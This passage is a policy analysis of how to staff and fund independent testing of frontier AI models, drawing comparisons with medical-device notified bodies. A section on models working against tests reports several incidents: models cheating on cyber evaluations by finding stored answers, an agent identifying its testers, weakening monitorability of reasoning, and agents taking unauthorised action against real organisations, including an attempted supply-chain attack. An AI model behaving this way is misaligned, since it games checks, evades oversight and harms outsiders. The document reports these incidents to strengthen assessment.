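Developers can also withdraw access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September 2026 that AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited press reports that, by 11 October, the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. AISI was testing an unreleased OpenAI model again by 10 November.

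The interruption may have been partial, because AISI published results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. It happened even though AISI's staff and budget had not shrunk and no client had stopped paying it. A public assessor does not depend on client fees but can still lose access, here apparently because of a foreign government's decision. If access to future AI systems replaces future income in the earlier model of client-paid fees, an assessor that feared losing access would have a similar reason to be lenient.

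### Days to test and money for computing

Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessors rarely have more than a few weeks with a model and often have only days. In at least one recent case, the testing period was that short. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI tested a version of the model from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model within about a week.

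An assessor can do a lot of testing in four days by running many copies of a model at once. AISI completed 12 attempts at its hardest hacking test, and the median successful attempt took 15.4 hours. At that length, 12 attempts run one after another would take about 185 hours, or nearly eight days. A short window is a bigger problem when the first results are puzzling and someone has to read the records, form an explanation and design a new test.

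The computing budget also affects test results. Assessors usually cap the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in each attempt. AISI found that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. Its joint work with Irregular reached a similar conclusion about hacking tests. An assessor that can afford only short attempts may therefore report that a model cannot do something that a determined attacker with more money could get it to do.

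Token budgets vary widely even within AISI. It has estimated trends in hacking ability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but allowed up to 100 million for each attempt at a simulated attack on a company. Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the computing budget, staff and specialised tools of the developer's own teams.

Rare failures are especially expensive to find because a model's behaviour varies between attempts. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt in a thousand, an assessor needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At $168 per attempt, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest test, 3,000 attempts would cost about $500,000. With 12 attempts, the assessor would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour.

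### Contracts and the right to publish

Assessors and developers almost always work under confidential contracts that they negotiate case by case, according to Brundage and colleagues. Regulators and the public rarely see the contracts' terms on scope, access and publication. Developers often summarise the results in the documents they publish with a new model, sometimes without naming the assessor. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions outside testing but typically doesn't name the testers.

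Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of how an assessor got a model to help with a weapon could help someone else do the same, and publishing test questions makes them useless for the next model. METR has found a partial solution. When Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, METR read the unredacted version and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had only Anthropic's word that the redactions were justified.

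Eight assessor organisations, including METR, SecureBio, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Like Team-NB's code of conduct for notified bodies, these standards can bind only members, and a developer can hire an assessor that isn't one.

AISI publishes more about its methods and findings than other government assessors do, but its reports can still come too late to affect a release. It published its hacking results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI may well have received the results earlier, but its customers had to wait for publication.

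### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and a developer that signs and complies is presumed to conform with the Act. Brundage and colleagues report that many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

The code requires its signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model has gone on sale, at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. A signatory that cannot find one can therefore comply with the code without an outside evaluation.

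Under the MDR, a manufacturer that cannot find a notified body for a new device normally has to wait, and this caused a queue. The code avoids such a queue, but under it a shortage of assessors leaves the public with less scrutiny instead of later products.

The exception also gives developers an incentive to offer poor terms. Suppose a developer offers three assessors five days with its new model, no access to reasoning text and a contract that forbids publication. One is busy, and the other two refuse because they could not do a proper job. The developer has searched and found nobody, but whether that excuses it depends on how strictly the AI Office reads the rule. The Office would have to ask what terms the developer offered as well as whom it approached.

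The field has only a few hundred specialists, so such cases may not be rare. Brundage and colleagues think assessors could probably provide basic audits for most frontier developers by drawing on people in neighbouring fields. They do not think assessors could immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the most thorough audits.

The code also sets criteria for treating one model as "similarly safe" to another, and an assessor could use such criteria to avoid starting again after every small change. Device makers claim equivalence for a similar purpose, and the mandarin-net test showed how easily an assessor can accept a false claim, so somebody needs to test whether the models are in fact similar.

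### Keeping up with hacking ability

AISI's work on cybersecurity is the clearest evidence that an outside assessor can keep up with the most capable models. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

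AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

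| Model | Completed attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

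AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still informative, because AISI measured a large change in ability between successive models from the same developer at a modest computing cost, perhaps $7,000 for all the successful attempts.

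Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a change in the same direction with different tests. It compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges based on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones. On a second set, which required complete attacks, the average rose from 27 to 59 per cent. Both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, which suggests that human judgements of difficulty do not reliably predict how difficult a challenge is for a model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, so Irregular could still measure improvement in a stronger one.

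Zero Energy has almost no such room. Once a model succeeds every time, the range can show only that a successor is faster or cheaper. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI spent five months on a test that was too easy the first time it was run on these models.

The speed of progress explains part of this. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long the same tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, this length slightly more than doubles in the five months engineers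 spend building a range. AISI therefore has to design ranges for models that do not exist yet, and it has repeatedly underestimated how fast models improve.

The results also agreed with OpenAI's own judgement. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI had said before Astra's release that it could not rule out this level, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch. AISI said its results supported the rating for both models. Agreeing with a developer that has rated its own product as dangerous is a weaker test of an assessor's independence than finding a model dangerous when its developer has said it is safe.

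AISI's coverage is wide but uneven. AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, or roughly one every three or four weeks. Yet its December report on Zero Energy covers only OpenAI's models, and AISI expects to test other developers' models in future. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed one Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the tests, which included turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

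Assessors don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. AISI evaluated two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Assessors can also examine the inside of these models, but only after the release, when it is too late to stop it.

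### When the model works against the test

Cyber ranges measure whether a model can do something when it tries. Assessors struggle more when the model takes a shortcut, recognises the test or conceals what it is doing.

In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model could, for instance, earn a high score by finding the answer stored in the test environment, without showing that it can break into anything. AISI deserves credit for noticing the cheating, but the finding means that an assessor cannot trust a score until somebody has checked how the model obtained it.

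Models can also learn who is testing them. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the timeline of AISI's research. An assessor who wants to know how a model acts in ordinary use can therefore no longer assume that the model will mistake a test for ordinary use. The experiment does not show that the agent behaved better because it had found out it was being tested.

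Reading a model's reasoning text is one way to find out what it is doing, but that text is becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests of models to track the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. This matters for outsiders because, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, so people need to be able to follow what agents do and reconstruct what happened after an incident.

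If the reasoning text becomes a poor guide, an assessor loses something similar to a set of factory records. An assessor with gray-box access may then have little advantage over one who sees only outputs, and access to the model's internals becomes more valuable. Few assessors have that access today, and fewer have the skill to use it.

AISI has also learned that a test can harm outsiders. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, its AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident itself. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, an attack that compromises software other people rely on. By October it had changed the security of its testing environment and acknowledged that work remained. Assessors of frontier AI therefore need specialists in containment. Few device notified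 bodies would have had any reason to hire them, because testing the gel in an implant does not carry this risk.

### How far the comparison with devices holds

OpenAI releases models much faster than notified bodies certify devices. AISI evaluated GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI had followed it with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly one new model every two months. Under the MDR, a quality-system and product certificate together usually take 13 to 24 months. At this rate OpenAI would release between six and eleven models in that time, so no assessor could apply the device timetable to each of them.

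But AI assessors can reuse their tests. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and then tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it in four days. AISI can use the same range on other developers' models for as long as it remains difficult enough. Most of the work is therefore done between releases, and an assessor needs steady funding to do it, because fees charged per model would arrive after the tests had to be ready.

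Frontier AI assessment looks easier to staff than device assessment because there are fewer products. By October 2024 device manufacturers had filed about eight MDR applications for every assessor at a notified body. AISI had roughly three technical staff for every system it had studied. The comparison is crude because many of AISI's technical staff do research and a frontier model takes far more work to assess than most devices. But it suggests that a few hundred more specialists would add a lot to the capacity of AI assessors and little to that of Europe's notified bodies.

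The small number of frontier AI developers makes it harder for assessors to stay independent. A notified body that loses one manufacturer has many others, but an assessor that offends one frontier developer may lose access to a large share of the models worth testing, and it cannot replace them. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure as implicit and cite no case in which an assessor softened a finding because of it. The PIP judgments also left open whether such pressure led TÜV Rheinland to soften its findings.

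Standards are another weakness. Assessors disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, and they often don't state the criteria for passing a test. AISI's December report uses OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold. The equivalent for medical devices would be a manufacturer deciding how much metal its hip implant might shed and the notified body confirming the measurement. Devices, however, have legal requirements and many technical standards. Part of AISI's new funding is meant for developing technical standards, which would let assessors test against something other than a developer's policy.

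Medical devices are only a partial parallel for AI models that behave differently under test. An unannounced visit is the obvious remedy when a factory hides things from its auditors, as PIP did. But an AI developer may be entirely honest and still submit a model that can detect that it is being tested. Assessors can try to make tests look like ordinary use, but OpenClaw's success in identifying AISI shows how difficult that has become. Examining records of what a model did for real customers might be a closer equivalent to the surprise visit, but assessors rarely see those records.

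AI assessors have one advantage that device auditors lacked, because their tools improve along with the product. AISI has released Transect, a program that helps people follow what an agent did during a long test. It has also released optstop, which ends tests early once the result is precise enough and redirects the saved computing power to where uncertainty remains. AISI has also used frontier models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform.

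These tools speed up some tasks much more than others. Suppose an assessment takes 20 working days to design and 10 to review, and a new tool makes the review ten times faster. The total falls by 30 per cent, from 30 days to 21, and design accounts for 20 of those. To shorten the assessment much further, the assessor would need AI that could help design the test.

An assessor that relies on AI for this work would also depend on the companies it assesses, since they make the most capable models. If a developer's model reviews test records for its successor, the two models may share blind spots, as notified bodies tend to. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk. People could also check a random sample of the reviews to measure how much the models miss.

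## Proposals to build assessor capacity and the evidence behind each

In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House that each would engage an external auditor by 31 December. The field they would hire from has only a few hundred specialists. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could therefore keep its promise just by signing a contract. Each company also has until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for its safety controls, so its auditor may start before those standards exist.

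Demand alone will not produce competent assessors. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed several ways to increase the supply, most of them borrowed from industries with longer experience of auditing. Hardly any of the evidence for these proposals comes from AI assessment.

### What American law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. As signed in 2025, the law does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's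 choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports rather than compulsory outside tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports such state laws but says transparency alone is not enough.

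Three federal proposals, none of which is law, would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards; most measures start after 18 months |
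| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Congress would therefore have to choose between public and private assessors, which is the choice that Stein and colleagues tried to inform.

### Public assessors for the most critical tests

Stein and colleagues drew their nine cases from aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in all three tasks. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check only the auditors.

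They turned these cases into a three-step procedure for assigning AI audits. A government first asks how critical an audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify the developer's claims, and how sensitive the information is. For a critical audit, it should use a public body or an auditor it appoints. For other audits, it asks who already has the staff, skill and access, or could build them efficiently, and how many audits there will be. Finally, it matches the audit to a suitable kind of auditor.

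A public body would test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the possible harm is great, the methods are unsettled and the results are dangerous to publish. An accountancy firm could check whether a developer's safety committee met as often as its policy required.

The proposal addresses the dependence on fees that may have affected TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP, but the evidence for it is thin. Stein and colleagues ranked the industries using rough proxies. For example, they estimated public concern from the number of news search results and the rarity of auditors' skills from market salaries. Besides the pattern described at the start, they found that public bodies do more where a few companies dominate the market. Following earlier theory, they assumed that a regime works well when its auditors suit such conditions, but they did not test this.

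Their estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff has a similar weakness. They derived it by comparison with fields such as nuclear safety and life sciences, and scaled it by the industry's risk, size and concentration. They call it a first approximation and acknowledge that an industry's size may not predict how many audits it needs.

Aviation, one of their examples of strong public involvement, also shows the risk of delegation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to carry out parts of certification on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and FAA specialists did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing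 346 people. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

Boeing's authorised employees had access and knew the aircraft far better than most outsiders could, but 39 per cent of respondents to a 2016 internal survey, later published by congressional investigators, perceived undue pressure. Congress tightened the rules in 2020, but delegation continued because the FAA does not have enough specialists to do everything itself. The lesson for AI is that a public body needs people who can repeat the critical parts of the work it delegates, because officials who can only check that the paperwork is complete will miss the kinds of problems the FAA missed.

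Since the 1990s, the FDA's third-party review programme has let manufacturers of some low-risk and moderate-risk devices pay an accredited private reviewer to examine their application. The reviewer sends a recommendation to the FDA, which makes the final decision. Unlike a notified body, a lenient reviewer therefore cannot put a device on the market alone. However, FDA staff often repeated the private reviews, so manufacturers had little reason to pay for one, and few did. The FDA has since tried to cut routine repetition, but every cut makes it rely more on the reviewer's judgement.

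Critics of public assessors say that governments hire slowly and pay badly. Stein and colleagues themselves describe public bodies' resources as inflexible. The growth of Britain's AISI suggests that money and interesting work can overcome these problems. A government also needs fewer specialists if it reserves them for critical tests. Political interference is a harder objection to answer, since AISI apparently lost access to American models for a time because of a decision in Washington.

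### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

If private assessors do much of the work, someone has to decide which are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities, so an organisation might qualify to test biological risks but not hacking. These endorsements would be more informative than the AI Act's single code for generative AI.

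They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for frontier AI generally. At Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at Level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company. TÜV Rheinland could not have done this at PIP because it relied on batch records that PIP had written.

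The levels would make it harder for a developer to present a few days of outside testing as a full audit. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A finding might lapse when the developer updates the model, whereas a device certificate normally lasts five years.

An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the accredited assessors. It would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Its inspectors reopen a selection of audits and check the work. In 2023 they found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46 per cent of the audits they examined. The inspectors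 choose many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The figure suggests that reinspection is good at finding poor work but has not eliminated it after two decades.

*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) takes accreditation and independence rules from the notified-body system and adds two layers of disclosure. Assessors would publish their methods and standards in aggregate, and give each client a compact certificate or score. The paper also proposes a structure inside the assessed company, similar to a board's audit committee, to help specialists from different disciplines understand one another. The six companies' January target for a meeting of an independent board committee is a small step in that direction.

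Strict liability is an alternative to extensive supervision. Some scholars of financial markets would make auditors pay for harm, up to a cap, even when they were not careless. Langenbucher argues that this would not suit AI because the rules that assessors apply are still changing. An assessor that must pay for failures nobody knew how to test for may refuse the riskiest clients or leave the market. But proving carelessness can take more than a decade, as the French litigation over PIP shows.

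Notified bodies were accredited too, which is the obvious objection to copying them. Designating authorities had approved every body that the undercover reporters approached in 2012. Langenbucher's plan can overcome this objection only if AI accreditation measures what the older system did not. The factory-audit study found that detected violations were more strongly linked to practical training than to graduate degrees, which is a reason to make candidates demonstrate their skill, for example through the planted-fault test suggested earlier.

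### Who pays and who chooses

Under the usual arrangement, an assessor that offends its client may lose the client's future fees. Several payment schemes would remove this risk by having a government collect the money and appoint the assessor.

With a levy, every developer pays into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue. The PCAOB gets most of its money this way, from the companies whose auditors it inspects. Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI assessors with both industry fees and public money. In a pool, a regulator appoints assessors from a list of qualified ones that it keeps, and they are paid from the fund.

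If the developer cannot dismiss the assessor, *q* in the earlier formula falls to zero and the assessor no longer protects any income by being lenient. This holds only if the law also guarantees the assessor access to the developer's models. Otherwise, even an assessor paid from a levy would have reason to please a developer that could exclude it from the next model.

The Gujarat experiment supports central payment as part of a package, but it does not show that a levy would work alone. Random assignment requires several qualified candidates, and some areas of frontier AI may not have them. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. A regulator could do this and still choose at random whenever more than one auditor qualifies.

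Strict security rules for everyone in the assessor pool are justified because developers may reasonably worry about trusting an unfamiliar assessor with secrets worth billions. This concern does not justify letting developers choose their own assessor, but a regulator could let a developer reject one appointment on security grounds if the developer gave its reasons in writing.

Insurers could pay assessors instead. An insurer that covers harm from a model loses money if its assessor misses a fault, so it has a reason to want accurate assessments. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require explicit AI cover from frontier companies that sell to the state. Two of their contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from these measures.

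Insurance suits frequent, moderate losses better than catastrophes. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm and has a 0.1 per cent annual chance of happening, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The insurer's expected annual loss is $1 million, while society's is $100 million. An extra assessment that costs $5 million and halves the risk for a year would reduce society's expected loss by $50 million but the insurer's by only $500,000, so the insurer will not buy it. The proposal therefore works least well for the risks that most worry people about frontier AI.

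A regulator could pay assessors from its own budget, as the British government does for AISI. Assessors would then take no money from developers, but they would be exposed to budget cuts and to pressure from ministers who want good relations with AI companies.

Much of the new money for evaluation comes from a developer and its chosen partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. It also acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. The investment may train many evaluators, but it does not address the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment measured.

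### Finding and keeping specialists

No existing assessor has deep expertise in every risk, so Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia, in which specialist organisations share an audit. One member might test for hacking risks, another for biological risks, and an accountancy or security firm might examine the company's controls. This makes good use of scarce experts, but each member could miss a problem that isn't clearly within its part of the audit. PIP's fraud was missed in this way by both the team that read the design file and the auditors who visited the factory. One organisation should therefore hold all the evidence and be responsible for the overall conclusion.

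Secondments can spread expertise faster than training can. Stein and colleagues imagine teams of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The developer's employees know how the model was built and where problems are likely. They could explain the system or help set up a test, but the Boeing case is a reason to leave judging the evidence to others.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and assessors, in both directions. These rules protect independence but reduce capacity, by an amount that depends on how broadly a government writes them. If a recruit comes from one of ten developers, a rule against assessing any developer for three years would waste nearly all of that recruit's knowledge, while a rule that covers only the former employer would leave nine developers to work on.

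Moves in the other direction matter because an assessor's employee who hopes for a job at a developer may avoid offending it. Requiring staff to wait six months before taking such a job might deter people from joining the assessor, unless it keeps paying them during the wait. If 20 people left each year on salaries of $300,000, paying them all for six months would cost $3 million a year. That would be modest for a national regime but a heavy expense for an organisation the size of Apollo Research.

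Nobody has tested these rules on AI assessors. The evidence for higher pay is also indirect, since the Gujarat experiment raised fees together with several other changes.

AI tools could reduce the number of people needed. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to automate procedures wherever they can, which would also make audits easier to repeat. They also suggest having an AI system analyse material too sensitive to hand over and give the assessor only a summary. A developer might then allow questions about training data that it would never let an outsider read. But the assessor would have to verify that the system had seen the real data and left nothing out, because otherwise the summary would be no more reliable than a document written by the company.

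### Evaluators inside the company

Since September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes this one of five principles for legislation, alongside company risk assessments, outside testing, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. Government agencies or organisations they license would have to test frontier models. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check that safety practices were adequate and worked as described. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

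Resident evaluators would address the largest gap in current access, which is that outsiders usually see a model late and briefly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before release, much of the risk depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if the proposal were adopted, but the argument is sound. A resident evaluator would also see the company's day-to-day operations, which the inspectors in the PIP case did not see at the factory.

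Amodei's speed limit would also give outside assessors, who now often have only days, more time to evaluate a model. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The restriction would not necessarily delay the model's public release, so the extra time would help most with dangers that arise inside the company. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day version.

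The first trial, announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), has begun. It gives employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. The update also set criteria for evaluators, including expertise in how tests go wrong and no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

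*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from the work if it were bound by the rules for accountants.

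A law could fix some of this by guaranteeing the evaluators' access, rotating them and letting them report to a regulator without the company's consent. But the field is so small that a law could not easily supply experts who have no friends in it. Evaluators may also grow more familiar with a company's staff the longer they work on site. In the study of factory audits, teams with a returning member found slightly fewer violations, although those auditors only visited the factories and were not based there.

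Amodei's September essay cited bank supervisors as a precedent. They have legal powers that METR lacks, but an assessor with access and authority may still fail to use them. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse concluded that its own supervisors had found weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough.

Some opponents object to the legislation as a whole. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) relays a report that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A large developer can afford audits and lawyers, while a new competitor may not. Sacks has also said that safety is up to the developers and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

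Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulating AI but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of wanting to lock in its dominance.

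Parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-interest. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that compliance should not shield companies from liability. Lifland thinks the plan is too weak but supports the three measures on assessment. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that leaders of several rival companies asked for strict limits around the same time. However, established rivals could share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

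The details of outside testing pose a more serious risk of capture than the principle does. If the law copied Anthropic's current arrangements, the company's evaluators would qualify immediately and the company would keep a say over what they published. A legislature can reduce that risk by giving an independent body the power to write the standards, appoint the evaluators and decide on redactions.

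### Staff for ten developers

To estimate how many people a full regime would need, suppose it covers ten developers that each release four significant models a year. OpenAI has recently released more than that, and others fewer. Each model needs testing in four areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, loss of control, and safeguards. Suppose also that a specialist has 40 productive weeks a year after holidays, training and illness.

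| Task | Assumption | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 40 models × 4 areas × 4 people × 5 weeks | 3,200 | 80 |
| Building new tests | 4 areas × 4 tests × 6 people × 20 weeks | 1,920 | 48 |
| Resident evaluators | 6 people at each developer, all year | – | 60 |
| Governance and security audits | 10 developers × 8 people × 10 weeks | 800 | 20 |
| Repeat assessments | One-tenth of model testing | 320 | 8 |
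| All specialists | | | 216 |
| Management, legal and other support | 30% of all staff | | 93 |
| Total | | | 309 |

The six residents per developer match the size of METR's team at Anthropic, and the 20 weeks per test are close to the five months that AISI spent on its hardest cyber range. The support share resembles that of device notified bodies. The other figures are guesses. The total falls to about 200 with two models a year and three residents at each developer, and rises to about 520 with eight models and twelve residents.

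These estimates agree with the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues suggested, but two rough estimates can agree by accident. Comparing the requirement with the present workforce is more useful, because a single regime would need 216 of the world's few hundred specialists. If the United States and the EU each built a regime without accepting the other's results, they would compete for nearly everyone in the field.

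Money is less of an obstacle. Employing 309 people would cost about $124 million a year, assuming $400,000 per person including overheads. Spending $500,000 on computing for each of the 160 tests (one model in one risk area) would add $80 million. The total of about $204 million is roughly half of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest each year.

Recruitment takes longer. AISI added about 70 technical staff in 20 months. At that rate, a new body would need about five years to hire 216 specialists. Three bodies each hiring at that rate could together hire 216 in under two years, if they didn't take people from one another.

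The estimate is also relevant to the accusation of capture. If ten developers shared the cost equally, each would pay about $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. A levy proportional to revenue would remove most of this disadvantage for newcomers.

### How high to set the bar, and when

A demanding entry test keeps out incompetent assessors but also rejects some competent ones, which shrinks a supply that is already too small. Making the test easier produces more certified assessors, but some of them will certify dangerous models as safe. Accreditors can reduce this tradeoff but not eliminate it.

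In a hypothetical example, 40 organisations apply for accreditation. Half are competent and find 80 per cent of serious faults, while the other half find 50 per cent. The accreditor tests them by planting faults in a model and setting a pass mark. If the faults are equally hard to find and finding one does not help with another, the binomial distribution gives the expected results.

| Planted faults | Pass mark | Competent bodies accredited (of 20) | Weak bodies accredited (of 20) |
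|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 19.3 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 17.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 13.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 14 | 18.3 | 1.2 |

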